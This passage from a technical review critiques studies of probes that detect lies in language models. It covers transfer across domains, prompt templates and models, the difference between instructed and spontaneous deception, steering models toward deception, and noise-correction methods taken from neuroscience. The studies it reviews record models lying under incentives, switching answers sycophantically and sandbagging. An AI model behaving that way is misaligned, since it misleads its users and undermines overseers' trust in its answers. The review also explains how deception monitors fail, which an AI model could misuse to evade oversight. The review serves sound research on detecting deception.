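In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes to separate lies from honest answers in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. Every probe scored an AUROC of 1.000 on the two domains it was not trained on. However, the honest prompts were all short, direct questions, while the lie prompts all used one roleplay template that began "Let's play a fiction game". Nyoma concedes that the probe may have learned this difference in wording. The word "game" alone would separate the classes in every domain, so we would expect perfect transfer whether or not the model has a general representation of lying.

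The paper then changes the prompt format to a bluffing game, in which the model has to make the user believe something false. This experiment also tests transfer between three models. Activations from different models are not directly comparable, so Nyoma represents each one as a list of 48 numbers, which are its similarities to the activations for 48 fixed reference prompts.

| What changed between training and testing | Mean AUROC |
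|---|---|
| Domain (ordinary activations) | 1.000 |
| Model (48-number description) | 0.933 |
| Lie format (48-number description) | 0.873 |
| Model and lie format (48-number description) | 0.821 |

Changing the format as well as the model lowers the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.821. Under the simple Gaussian model from the worked example, that is a loss of nearly 40% of the separation between lies and honest answers. Some of the transfer between models therefore depended on the template, but most of it did not. (The paper says in one place that 16 of the 18 format-crossing results were significant, and in another that only one was not.)

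Nyoma concludes that the signal "is not a template artifact". It is certainly not just the phrase "fiction game", but both formats are games that tell the model to say something false. A probe could therefore pass this test by detecting that instruction rather than a lie.

Steering did not support the stronger reading. When Nyoma added the "lie" direction to honest runs, the model gave a plausible false answer in 0 of 8 cases. Instead, it wrote fiction-like text, such as "Harmony" for Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest. I would roughly expect this from a direction for fiction, but a direction taken from the bluffing prompts did no better.

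Length is another possible cue, because it takes more words to ask for a lie than to ask a question. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until they were as long as the lie prompts, with mixed results:

- **Between languages:** A probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, both before and after padding.
- **Between Qwen and SmolLM2:** Transfer survived, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90.
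- **Between Phi-3 and the other models:** Transfer collapsed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3 it fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means that the probe ranked almost every honest prompt as more deceptive than the lies.

The paper leaves the Phi-3 result unresolved because the filler affects that model unusually strongly. The paper reports no length control for transfer between domains or between formats.

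Padding also weakens the evidence from the successful results. If only the honest prompts contain filler, a probe can identify them by the filler just as well as it could by their shortness. A safer control would add filler to both classes, or use honest and dishonest instructions that are naturally the same length.

### What the choice of prompt explains

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much a deception probe's performance depends on the prompts used to train it. Each factual statement in their training data is supplied as the model's response to two system prompts (the instructions that come before a conversation), one honest and one dishonest. The default prompts tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Since the response is identical, any difference in its activations comes from the instruction.

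The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompt pairs, factual statements, layers and selections of words. The prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the selection of words. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair accounted for 71.0%.

Natarajan and colleagues take this to show that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The result suggests that the subject of the statements hardly matters, but it could reflect either intent or wording. The two classes differ only in the instruction, so changing it changes everything the probe could learn, including the instruction's vocabulary. The percentages also depend on which prompts and layers the researchers tried. In a sweep over very different prompts and three fairly similar layers,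 the prompts will account for more of the variance.

A second experiment is more useful here because the researchers phrased its test scenarios differently from the training prompts. The scenarios covered 16 types of deception, such as evasion, forgery and hoaxes. The probe trained for a given type ranked in the top three for that type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. Many probes did well on several types, so much of the signal seems to be common to different kinds of deception. The signal evidently persists when the wording changes, although the scenarios still told the model whether to deceive.

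The probes performed much worse on ten existing deception datasets with more varied situations. The default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so there was plenty of information for a probe to use. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the choice used the test results.

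The default probe often flagged harmless fiction as deceptive. On questions where the model was under pressure to lie about facts it knew, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than chance. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flags a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

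### Designing around the wording

Researchers can rule out most of these explanations when they design the prompts. The remedies below address different cues, so a careful study would combine them.

| Remedy | Example for a lie probe | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cross wording with label | Use the fiction game with both "answer truthfully" and "answer falsely", and do the same without the game | The words that ask for truth or falsehood still differ |
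| Hold out whole templates | Train on some ways of asking for a lie and test on others | The templates may all share a cue, such as an explicit instruction to lie |
| Match length | Write honest and dishonest instructions with the same number of tokens | Every other cue, including any filler |
| Use control labels | Divide neutral templates into two arbitrary groups and train a probe to tell the groups apart | A probe that beats the control may still detect something other than lying |

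Crossing is the most direct remedy because it makes a suspected cue useless for predicting the label. But it only works for cues the researcher has thought of, and some cues are hard to separate from the variable. For example, it is difficult to ask for a lie without referring to falsehood. One option, used in some experiments on truth probes, is to change what counts as the expected answer.

Holding out templates also protects against cues nobody has thought of, provided there are enough templates. Suppose that an incidental feature, such as a comma in the first sentence, has a 50% chance of appearing in any template. With k templates per class, the probability that it separates the training classes perfectly is

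2 × (1/2)²ᵏ

With one template per class, this probability is 1/2, so about half of all such features predict the label perfectly, however many questions the researcher combines with the templates. With four per class, it is 1/128, so about eight out of 1,000 independent features would still separate the training classes, but they would be unlikely to separate the classes in a set of held-out templates. So 200 pairs of prompts built from one pair of templates provide only one example of how the classes differ in wording. Confidence intervals should reflect the number of templates rather than prompts.

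Adding more templates does not help when a cue varies with the label in every template. If asking for a lie always takes more words than asking for the truth, prompt length will predict the label in the held-out templates too, so the researcher has to match length separately.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control labels in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a second probe to predict it. If the second probe does nearly as well as the real one, the real probe's high accuracy may only show that it can memorise words. A researcher could apply the same idea to templates by training a probe on geography questions to tell two arbitrary groups of honest templates apart, then testing it on history questions with the same templates. The probe would probably transfer almost perfectly, which would show that transfer between topics proves little when the templates are shared.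 On held-out templates it should fall to chance, because the templates in each group have no common property for it to detect.

### Removing surface cues after the fact

Sometimes researchers have only one training dataset and can't rewrite its prompts. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to filter out the surface cues instead. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with roleplaying scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie. They tested the probes on two insider-trading tasks, in which a simulated trader reports or denies having used inside information, and a sandbagging task, in which the model deliberately performs badly.

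The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on the trading report, 0.874 on the denial and 0.606 on sandbagging. The researchers then reduced the activations to their 100 main directions of variation in the training data (principal components). Probes trained on the test tasks in this space reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The information was therefore available, but the roleplaying probe had learned the wrong combination of directions.

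A probe trained only on roleplaying transferred much better when it used small sets of components, 8 to 15 on average, found by a search that added one component at a time. It reached about 0.93 on the trading report and 0.83 on sandbagging. The search used labels from the test task to choose the components, so these figures are an upper bound on what a researcher could achieve without such labels. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily did no better than the full set of activations, so high weight in the training context was a poor predictor of transfer.

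Yoo and Skapars chose components without using labels from the test tasks. They asked a language model to describe each component from its most extreme training examples and rate how useful it would be on other tasks, with low ratings for surface cues and task-specific phrasing. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the trading report, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the upper bound. On sandbagging it scored only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. It also beat probes trained on the other 81 components, and on those two tasks it easily beat a probe restricted to the 19 components with the most variance. Comparing it with probes restricted to random sets of 19 components would show how much of the gain comes from the ratings.

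This adds a practical way to reduce reliance on wording, but it is weak evidence that the model represents deception with a single code. The sets chosen for the trading report and for sandbagging share only three components, and those chosen for the two insider-trading tasks share none. Part of the mismatch may come from the search, which can pick either of two components that work about equally well. Because the researchers did not remove the chosen components while the model was running, the experiment does not show whether the model uses any of them when it lies.

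## Instructed and spontaneous deception: transfer that works better in one direction

In 2009 Evelyn Eger and colleagues scanned people looking at small numbers, shown as dots or digits, and trained classifiers to identify the number from activity in the parietal cortex. Eger (2016) recounts in *Neuronal foundations of human numerical representations* that a classifier trained on digits worked just as well on dots, while one trained on dots was very accurate on other dots but at chance on digits.

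The group took this asymmetry as support for a neural network model of how people learn number symbols. In the model, only some of the neurons that respond to, say, four dots also learn to respond to the digit 4. A classifier trained on digits would rely on those shared neurons and so also work on dots, whereas one trained on dots would rely on many neurons that carry no information about digits.

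Another possible explanation, which Eger mentions in the review, is that digits evoke weaker or noisier patterns. Later results conflict with the 2009 result and with each other. Two studies found no transfer from digits to dots, although their participants had to compare each number with another as soon as it appeared. In *Shared Numerosity Representations Across Formats and Tasks Revealed with 7 Tesla fMRI*, Wilkey, Conrad and colleagues (2020) scanned 39 adults with a stronger magnet, which improves the signal, and found transfer in both directions in the parietal cortex. The left inferior frontal gyrus was the only region with significant transfer from digits to dots but not from dots to digits.

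### How noise makes transfer lopsided

van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, simulated two datasets with exactly the same code. Each had 900 voxels, of which 392 carried information. Half of those responded twice as strongly to the first condition as to the second, and the other half did the reverse. The only difference between the datasets was the amount of random noise in their 32 trials.

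Transfer was equally good in both directions when the two datasets were equally noisy. When one was noisier, transfer was better from that dataset to the cleaner one. The gap between directions exceeded 10 percentage points when the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 in one dataset and above 0.4 in the other.

It seems odd that worse training data should give better transfer. The formula from the worked example explains it, once it allows for a probe that has only estimated its direction:

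accuracy from A to B = Φ(SNR of B × cos θ × c)

Here SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, θ is the same angle as before, and c is the cosine between the direction the probe learned from A and A's true coding direction. Noise in the training data lowers c, but noise in the test data can reduce transfer more because it lowers the SNR of B.

On this scale, the simulation's ratios of 0.05 and 0.4 correspond to about 0.76 and 6.1. With 32 trials and 900 voxels, c for a simple probe along the difference between the class means is about 0.14 in the noisy dataset and 0.75 in the clean one. The noisy-trained probe has a poor direction, but the clean classes are so far apart that it still classifies 80% of the clean trials correctly. The clean-trained probe has a much better direction but classifies only 72% of the noisy trials correctly. This 9-point gap is close to the one in the simulation, which used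 other kinds of classifier.

van den Hurk and Op de Beeck attribute the weaker direction to the training data. In their account, a boundary between well-separated classes depends heavily on a few training examples, so it generalizes poorly. But they found the same asymmetry with linear discriminant analysis, which uses all the examples. By the formula, the clean-trained probe is actually the better one. A probe trained on the noisy dataset itself would get only about 54% of new noisy trials right, against 72% for the visitor.

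The noise explanation can be tested, because if the two codes are identical, a probe trained on the cleaner dataset should do at least as well on the noisier one as the noisier dataset's own probe. Eger's result doesn't easily fit this prediction, because the classifier trained on digits could decode digits and the one trained on dots could not. But the digit signal was weak, so the difference between low accuracy and chance may itself have been noise.

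The simulations also varied which voxels carried information. When the two datasets' informative voxels partly overlapped, smaller differences in noise were enough to produce an asymmetry, though it was smaller than with full overlap. When one dataset's informative voxels were a subset of the other's, transfer was better from the subset to the full set. With a subset of 20%, this happened even when both datasets had the same amount of noise.

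That last case resembles Eger's theory, but it also involves a difference in signal-to-noise ratio. With a fifth as many informative voxels, the class separation is √0.2, or 0.45, times as large. Suppose the full set has a ratio of 5 and both probes have learned their directions accurately. The subset then has a ratio of 2.2, and the cosine between the two codes is also 0.45. Transfer is 99% from subset to full set and 84% in the other direction. Converting both to normal scores and dividing by the ceilings gives a cosine of 0.45 each time. Because the cosine is the same in both directions, under this model the asymmetry reflects only the signal-to-noise ratios and the accuracy of the probes, and the evidence for a partly shared code is that the cosine is below 1.

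van den Hurk and Op de Beeck advise researchers to report both directions but to base conclusions about similarity on the better one. This is reasonable if the question is whether the contexts share any information at all, and if the researcher chooses the direction in advance. It is bad advice for judging how similar two codes are, because the better direction usually has the cleaner test data, where even a wide angle costs little accuracy.

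### Lies with and without an instruction

The probes in the previous section were mostly trained on models that had been told to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares such lies with ones that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told without being instructed to.

Each prompt contained a scenario, a fact and a question about the fact. In the instructed set, the model was also told to answer honestly, fabricate or omit information. In one example, it played a fleet operator who was asked whether a vehicle had finished a delivery on its own, when the vehicle had not. The spontaneous set replaced the instruction with an incentive to deceive. In one prompt, the model compiled a factory's safety logs and was asked about an injury that would bring heavy fines if reported. A second language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then labelled each spontaneous answer as honest, a fabrication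 or an omission.

Luikham fed the finished answers back through the model, recorded the activations and trained probes on them. The table gives the results at layer 35 of 80. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on honest answers and the accuracy on deceptive answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, answer | Instructed, answer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
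| Spontaneous, answer | Instructed, answer | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous, answer | Spontaneous, answer | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed, end of prompt | Spontaneous, answer | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt | Spontaneous, end of prompt | 0.530 | 0.604 |

Transfer was thus better from spontaneous to instructed deception (0.98) than in the reverse direction (0.89). The two results are not quite equivalent, because the probes were trained on different tokens. The instructed probe in the fourth row was trained on the last token of the prompt, before the answer began, because that version did best on spontaneous answers. The spontaneous probe in the second row was trained on the answers themselves.

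These results partly address the worry about wording. The spontaneous prompts never tell the model to lie, so a probe that detected only such an instruction would fail on them. But deceptive answers in both sets contradict or leave out a fact stated in the prompt, and a probe could detect that mismatch without detecting an intention to deceive. Luikham could test this by having the model read false answers that someone gave by mistake.

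Luikham suggests two reasons for the asymmetry. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that learns to find them also finds the obvious ones. Or the judge's imperfect labels may have kept the spontaneous probe from relying on details of its own setting. The simulation suggests a third explanation. Spontaneous deception has the lower ceiling, so it is the noisier set, and noise alone would make transfer better from spontaneous to instructed deception, even if the codes were the same.

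### Testing the noise explanation

Most of the gap between the two directions disappears when each probe's accuracy is divided by the ceiling for the answers it is tested on. The spontaneous probe reaches 98% of the ceiling on instructed answers, and the instructed probe reaches 96% on spontaneous ones. If the codes were identical, the instructed probe should have matched the ceiling of 0.934 on spontaneous answers, and its accuracy of 0.893 is close.

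Transfer looks weaker when measured by AUROC than by accuracy. Under the Gaussian model, the fall in AUROC from 0.981 to 0.918 means that the instructed probe achieves about two-thirds of the class separation of the probe trained on the spontaneous set, whereas the accuracies give a ratio of about 0.83. The two ratios differ because the scores are not Gaussian. If they were, accuracy could be at most 84% at an AUROC of 0.918, but the probe reached 89%. Probably a minority of deceptive answers received scores far on the honest side, which lowers the AUROC more than the accuracy. At the chosen threshold, the probe missed between 13% and 21% of the deceptive answers, depending on the random seed, but misclassified less than 5% of the honest ones.

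Some of the shortfall may come from the change of token position. The judge may also contribute, since a probe trained on its labels can learn its biases. In a check of 120 answers, Luikham found that the judge sometimes marked an answer as an omission merely because it left out a detail the user didn't need, though the judge used a different scale there from the one behind the training labels. A probe trained on the spontaneous set would score higher on that set by learning such a bias, which the instructed probe could not have learned.

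Near-perfect transfer in the other direction is weak evidence that the two codes are identical, because the ceiling is 1.000. That ceiling is compatible with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4.1, at which a probe 60 degrees away from the best direction would still reach 98%.

Luikham trained and tested probes for the type of deception on answers in both sets. The probes classified each answer as "honest", "fabrication" or "omission", and they did much worse in one direction.

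| Trained on → tested on | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous → instructed | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.940 |
| Spontaneous → spontaneous | 0.925 | 0.771 | 0.945 |
| Instructed → spontaneous | 0.164 | 0.393 | 0.995 |

Extra noise can't explain the last row. Noise would scatter answers across the boundary in both directions, so the probe would also misclassify many honest answers as deceptive. Instead, the probe classified nearly all the honest answers correctly but misclassified many of the deceptive ones as honest.

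The average over the three classes is 52%, compared with 33% for guessing. Luikham describes this result as no better than chance, which is true of fabrication but not of the average. The probe flagged about 0.5% of honest answers, at least 16% of fabrications and at least 39% of omissions, whereas a probe with no information would flag honest and deceptive answers equally often. So its scores separate honest from deceptive answers to some extent, but the boundary is in the wrong place.

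An offset could cause this, like the one in the worked example that left a probe catching only 16% of one class and nearly all of the other. But a weaker signal could also produce the 16%. Suppose instructed honest answers lie 3 standard deviations below the threshold and instructed lies 3 above it. If spontaneous honest answers lie in the same place as instructed ones, but spontaneous lies are only 2 standard deviations above them, those lies are 1 below the threshold and the probe again catches 16%. The AUROC would be 1.00 with the offset and 0.92 with the weaker signal, but Luikham gives no AUROC for the type probes.

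A direct check would keep the probe's weights and refit only its thresholds on a few labelled spontaneous answers. If the probe still confused fabrications with omissions, the model probably encodes the type of deception along different directions in the two settings. The yes-or-no probe shows a similar pattern in earlier layers. At layers 20 and 25, the probe trained on instructed answers scored exactly 0.500 on spontaneous ones, which is what a probe scores when it gives every answer the same label. Probes trained on spontaneous answers scored above 0.91 at those layers.

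### The opposite asymmetry in steering

Luikham also steered the model by adding or subtracting each deception direction at layers 19 to 32 while the model wrote its answers. Directions taken from the last token of the prompt worked best. The judge scored the new answers from 0 to 100 for fabrication and for omission.

| Prompts and type of deception scored | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
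|---|---|---|---|
| **Direction added** | | | |
| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6 | 85 | 46 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 50 | 76 | 88 |
| Told to be honest, fabrication | 0 | 78 | 22 |
| Told to be honest, omission | 1–2 | 82 | 81 |
| **Direction subtracted** | | | |
| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 50 | 17 | 14 |
| Told to deceive, fabrication | 91–93 | 7 | 38 |
| Told to deceive, omission | 80 | 14 | 40 |

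Instructed directions generally did better, even on spontaneous prompts, which is the reverse of the asymmetry for probes. Luikham suggests that instructed deception is more explicit in the model's activations, so its directions have stronger effects.

The noise explanation predicts this reversal too. A probe's score depends on how noisy the test data are. Steering doesn't classify test data, so its success depends on how accurately the researcher has estimated the direction. If the codes were identical, the direction estimated from the cleaner set would be closer to the true one and would steer better everywhere.

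The instructed direction did better in six of the eight rows. The two exceptions were for omission on spontaneous prompts, where the spontaneous direction was better at causing omissions and slightly better at preventing them. Noise in the spontaneous data can't explain an advantage for the spontaneous direction, so spontaneous omission may have a component of its own. It is hard to say more without confidence intervals for these scores. The samples were small in at least one comparison. Among spontaneous scenarios where the model originally fabricated, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the answers honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random ones. The first two percentages match 28 and 25 scenarios out of 29.

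Steering can succeed in both settings without a shared direction. At layer 35, on the last token of the prompt, the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Two nearly perpendicular directions could both make the model deceive, in different ways. Alternatively, the true directions could be quite similar, and a weak spontaneous signal could have made the estimate too noisy to show the similarity. This second explanation is plausible because the probes found almost no spontaneous signal at that token.

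### Correcting similarity for noise

On the answers themselves, the cosines between the instructed and spontaneous directions were much higher, at 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Luikham takes this as evidence of a shared component, which seems right, since both cosines are far above the 0.01 to 0.1 expected of unrelated directions. But a cosine of 0.5 could mean that the codes are only partly aligned, or that they are identical but were measured badly.

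Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. As Diedrichsen and Shahbazi (2024), in *Bayesian inference for correlations between brain activity patters*, point out, cross-classification easily shows that one condition carries some information about another, but the angle between the two representations is hard to estimate. They start from a formula that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. Noise shrinks a measured similarity in a predictable way, so dividing by the shrinkage recovers the true value:

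true similarity = measured similarity / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the share of a pattern's variance that comes from signal rather than noise. Suppose two coding directions have a measured cosine of 0.3 and reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.9. Dividing the measured cosine by the square root of the product of the reliabilities corrects for noise, and 0.3 / √(0.4 × 0.9) gives a true cosine of about 0.5. Noise therefore made the directions look less alike than they are.

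A researcher can estimate reliability by splitting a dataset into two halves and computing the direction in each. The cosine h between the two directions is the reliability of half the data, and 2h/(1 + h) is the reliability of all of it. For example, a cosine of 0.25 implies a reliability of 0.4 for the full dataset.

By this formula, if Luikham's instructed fabrication direction were perfectly reliable, identical codes would require the spontaneous direction to have a reliability of only 0.27, because the square root of 0.27 is 0.52. Directions estimated from two halves of the spontaneous data would then have a cosine of about 0.16. If the cosine were much higher, the codes would have to differ. Luikham does not report this split-half comparison.

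The simple correction works badly when the signal is weak. Diedrichsen and Shahbazi note that the estimated signal variance can be negative, which makes the formula unusable, and that the corrected similarity can exceed 1. *Pattern component modelling* treats each measured pattern as a true pattern plus random noise. It calculates how probable the data would be under each possible true correlation, taking the strengths of the signal and the noise into account. *Motor planning brings human primary somatosensory cortex into action-specific preparatory states* used this method to compare planning a finger movement with making it, testing correlations from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

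*Correlation models and hypothesis testing*, a tutorial for the method's software, PcmPy, shows how much noise can lower a measured correlation. In simulated data with a true correlation of 0.7, the ordinary correlation averaged 0.23. The tutorial then compares two imaginary brain areas, one with a true correlation of 0.7 and a weak signal, the other with a true correlation of 0.5 and a stronger signal. The model ranked them correctly, where ordinary correlations would not, with estimates of 0.83 and 0.50, although the first is well above the true value of 0.7.

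Diedrichsen, Fu and colleagues, in *Testing hypotheses about correlations between brain activation patterns*, found that the model's best estimate removes much of the effect of noise but remains biased. Their most successful procedure fits one correlation to the whole group of participants, then repeats the fit on many random resamplings of the group. If 1 falls outside the resulting confidence interval, the researcher can reject the hypothesis that the patterns are the same. Christophel, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding modelling for working memory research*, also found that noise strongly biases cross-classification accuracy and correlation. They compare the variance a model explains between conditions with the variance it explains within them.

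### What noise means in a language model

In *Representational models*, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte use "noise" to mean both the brain's varying response to the same stimulus and the measuring instrument's error. A language model has almost no noise of either kind. Running the same prompt twice produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences.

The "noise" in a probing experiment is the variation between prompts within a class. For example, lies about factory injuries and lies about deliveries have different activations because their subjects, lengths and phrasing differ. The formulas above still apply because this variation blurs the boundary between classes and makes the estimated coding direction depend on which prompts the researcher used. Here the prompts take the place of repeated measurements, and a researcher who splits the data should keep all versions of a scenario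 in the same half. Otherwise, the halves would agree partly because of their shared subject matter, and the direction would look more reliable than it is.

The correction also assumes that the noise in the two contexts is independent. If the instructed and spontaneous sets used the same scenarios, shared variation could raise their cosine even without a common code for deception.

The design can make one set noisier than the other, whatever the model does. Luikham ran every instructed scenario with an honest order and with deceptive ones, so the scenario's subject largely cancels when one class mean is subtracted from the other. In the spontaneous set, the model either lied in a given scenario or didn't, so the honest and deceptive answers came from different scenarios. Some of the variation between scenarios averages out as the set grows. But if the model lies more often when the fines are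 heavier, the spontaneous direction will also encode heavy fines. This difference would appear in both halves of the data, so a split-half estimate would include it in the signal, and no correction for noise would remove it. A researcher could remove it by sampling several answers to each spontaneous prompt and comparing honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt.

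## Truth probes that transfer between some domains and fail in others

In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that language models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a single direction. They found that probes trained on true and false sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" transferred to other topics and sentence structures. If that direction covered every subject, one probe could flag anything a model represents as false. Later studies found that truth probes transfer almost perfectly between some pairs of domains, but between others they fail or rank false statements above true ones.

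In an early example of poor transfer, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that an existing set of truth probes lost roughly 20% of their accuracy on negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) traces at least part of this problem to the choice of layer. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements about cities is nearly perfect on other such statements from layer 4, but its AUROC on negated statements is close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would give the same results, because true negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Australia", name mismatched pairs. By the middle layers, probes trained in the same way work on both kinds of statement. A failed transfer at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has no general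 representation of truth.

### The case for separate truth directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question was correct. They used seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and worked mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes transferred within a cluster of three sets that mostly test factual recall (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but the biology and mathematics sets fell outside this cluster.

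Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). The researchers also trained sparse probes, which use as few activations as possible, and most pairs shared less than 15% of their activations. They concluded that models have several "geometries of truth", which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

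"Orthogonal" overstates these results. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, whereas unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of 0.1 or less. Sparse probes also exaggerate the differences, because when several activations carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to pick one more or less arbitrarily.

When the probe directions for two contexts are 60 degrees apart, the drop in transfer depends on the within-context AUROC. Under the simple Gaussian model, an AUROC of 0.999 falls only to 0.94, but one of 0.85 falls to 0.70. Predicting whether a model got a question right is harder than telling whether a simple statement about Paris is true, so the same angle could look like successful transfer in Marks and Tegmark's experiments and failed transfer in these.

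The better evidence for separate directions comes from training on six tasks and testing on the seventh. Performance dropped substantially on every task. Even the best weighted sum of the six other probes, with weights chosen using labelled examples from the seventh task, did worse than a probe trained directly on that task. Part of what each task's probe uses therefore lies outside the space spanned by the other six.

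### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Zhuofan Ying and three co-authors argue that both sides are right, because general and specific truth directions exist in the same model. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They added three existing deception benchmarks and two new sets of lies:

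- **Sycophantic lies.** The researchers first asked the model science and maths questions to find out what it believed. They then asked again, with a note from a user who claimed expertise and suggested an answer. The model lied, by their definition, if it switched from its original answer to the user's.
- **Expectation-inverted lies.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user now expects falsehoods, a true statement counts as the lie.

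| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Ordinary types of truth | Either new set of lies | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | Ordinary types of truth | about 0.28 |
| All ten domains together | Each domain | about as high as the best single probe |

The AUROC of 0.28 is below chance because of how the researchers labelled the statements. On the inverted set, a perfect detector of literal truth would score 0, while a perfect detector of broken expectations would score 1. Both would give the same results on ordinary statements, where the user expects the truth. A probe trained on the inverted set is trained to label true statements as lies, so if it partly detects literal truth, it will rank ordinary statements backwards. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.72. The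 two settings therefore have something in common, even though 0.28 is a severe failure on the transfer test.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this effect in a game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained by rewards to play the game, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations. Since the required answer to a rival is the opposite of the true bit, the probe's AUROC for the required answer was 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the true bit on the same activations, so the model had not lost the information. However, this second probe had about twice as many training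 examples, and it may only be reading a stored copy of the bit from the prompt.

For sycophancy, transfer is close to chance rather than reversed. Each sycophantic lie is paired with an honest case that has the same question and user, but in which the user suggests the answer the model already believed. These pairs leave out cases in which the user disagrees and the model keeps its answer, so a probe could separate the two classes by detecting disagreement between the user and the model, without detecting the lie. The missing cases should be easy to find, since Llama-3.3-70B was sycophantic only 8.5% of the time.

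Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, reports much better transfer from sycophancy to false statements, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. But Pandey labels a prompt as sycophancy if the user's claim is wrong, whether or not the model agrees. Both probes are therefore trained to detect false claims, so the transfer is unsurprising. Pandey instead attributes the difference to method, arguing that probes trained on all the activations overfit, while differences between class means capture what the tasks share. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where the probes that transferred well were logistic regressions on all the activations.

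### Joint training can succeed without a common code

A probe trained on all ten domains worked well in all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as confirmation that domain-general truth directions exist. That is right in the sense that a single set of weights works in every domain, but the same result can occur when no two domains share any representation of truth.

Suppose a model stores truth in two numbers. True and false statements differ only in the first number in domain A and only in the second in domain B, so the truth directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). In both domains, each class mean lies three standard deviations of the noise from a common centre. A probe trained on A is right 99.9% of the time in A and 50% of the time in B. A probe trained on both domains learns the direction (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from each truth direction. This reduces the distance from each class mean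 to the centre, measured along the probe's direction, from 3 to 3/√2, or about 2.1 standard deviations. The joint probe is right 98% of the time in both domains.

With n perpendicular codes of equal strength, the best joint direction has a cosine of 1/√n with each of them, so

accuracy in each domain = Φ(SNR / √n)

For ten domains, this gives 83% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 and 97% at a ratio of 6, so strong signals make even ten completely separate codes look like one. Ying's domains would need a lower ratio, because the five ordinary types of truth already transfer to one another.

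The success of a joint probe rules out some possibilities. No linear probe can work on two domains whose coding directions are exactly opposite, because a probe that works in one will give reversed answers in the other. If the model encoded only literal truth, along the same direction in every context, a joint probe could not have worked on both ordinary and expectation-inverted statements. The model must also encode something else, such as whether a statement fits the role it has been given. But this is a weak constraint, because ten directions in an 8,192-dimensional space will almost never cancel out by accident.

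Azizian and colleagues found a gap between joint training and transfer. A probe trained on all seven of their tasks did nearly as well as the specialised probes, but probes trained on six tasks did poorly on the seventh. Adding up the weights of the seven specialised probes worked about as well as joint training. The researchers take this as confirmation that the directions are roughly orthogonal, because they expect overlapping directions to interfere when added. However, parallel directions would reinforce each other, and only opposed ones would cancel. The result still shows that a successful joint probe can be little more than a sum of separate ones.

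A more informative test trains on many domains and leaves one out, because wholly separate codes would give no transfer to the missing domain however many others the probe had seen. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, did this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with six sets of lies and honest answers:

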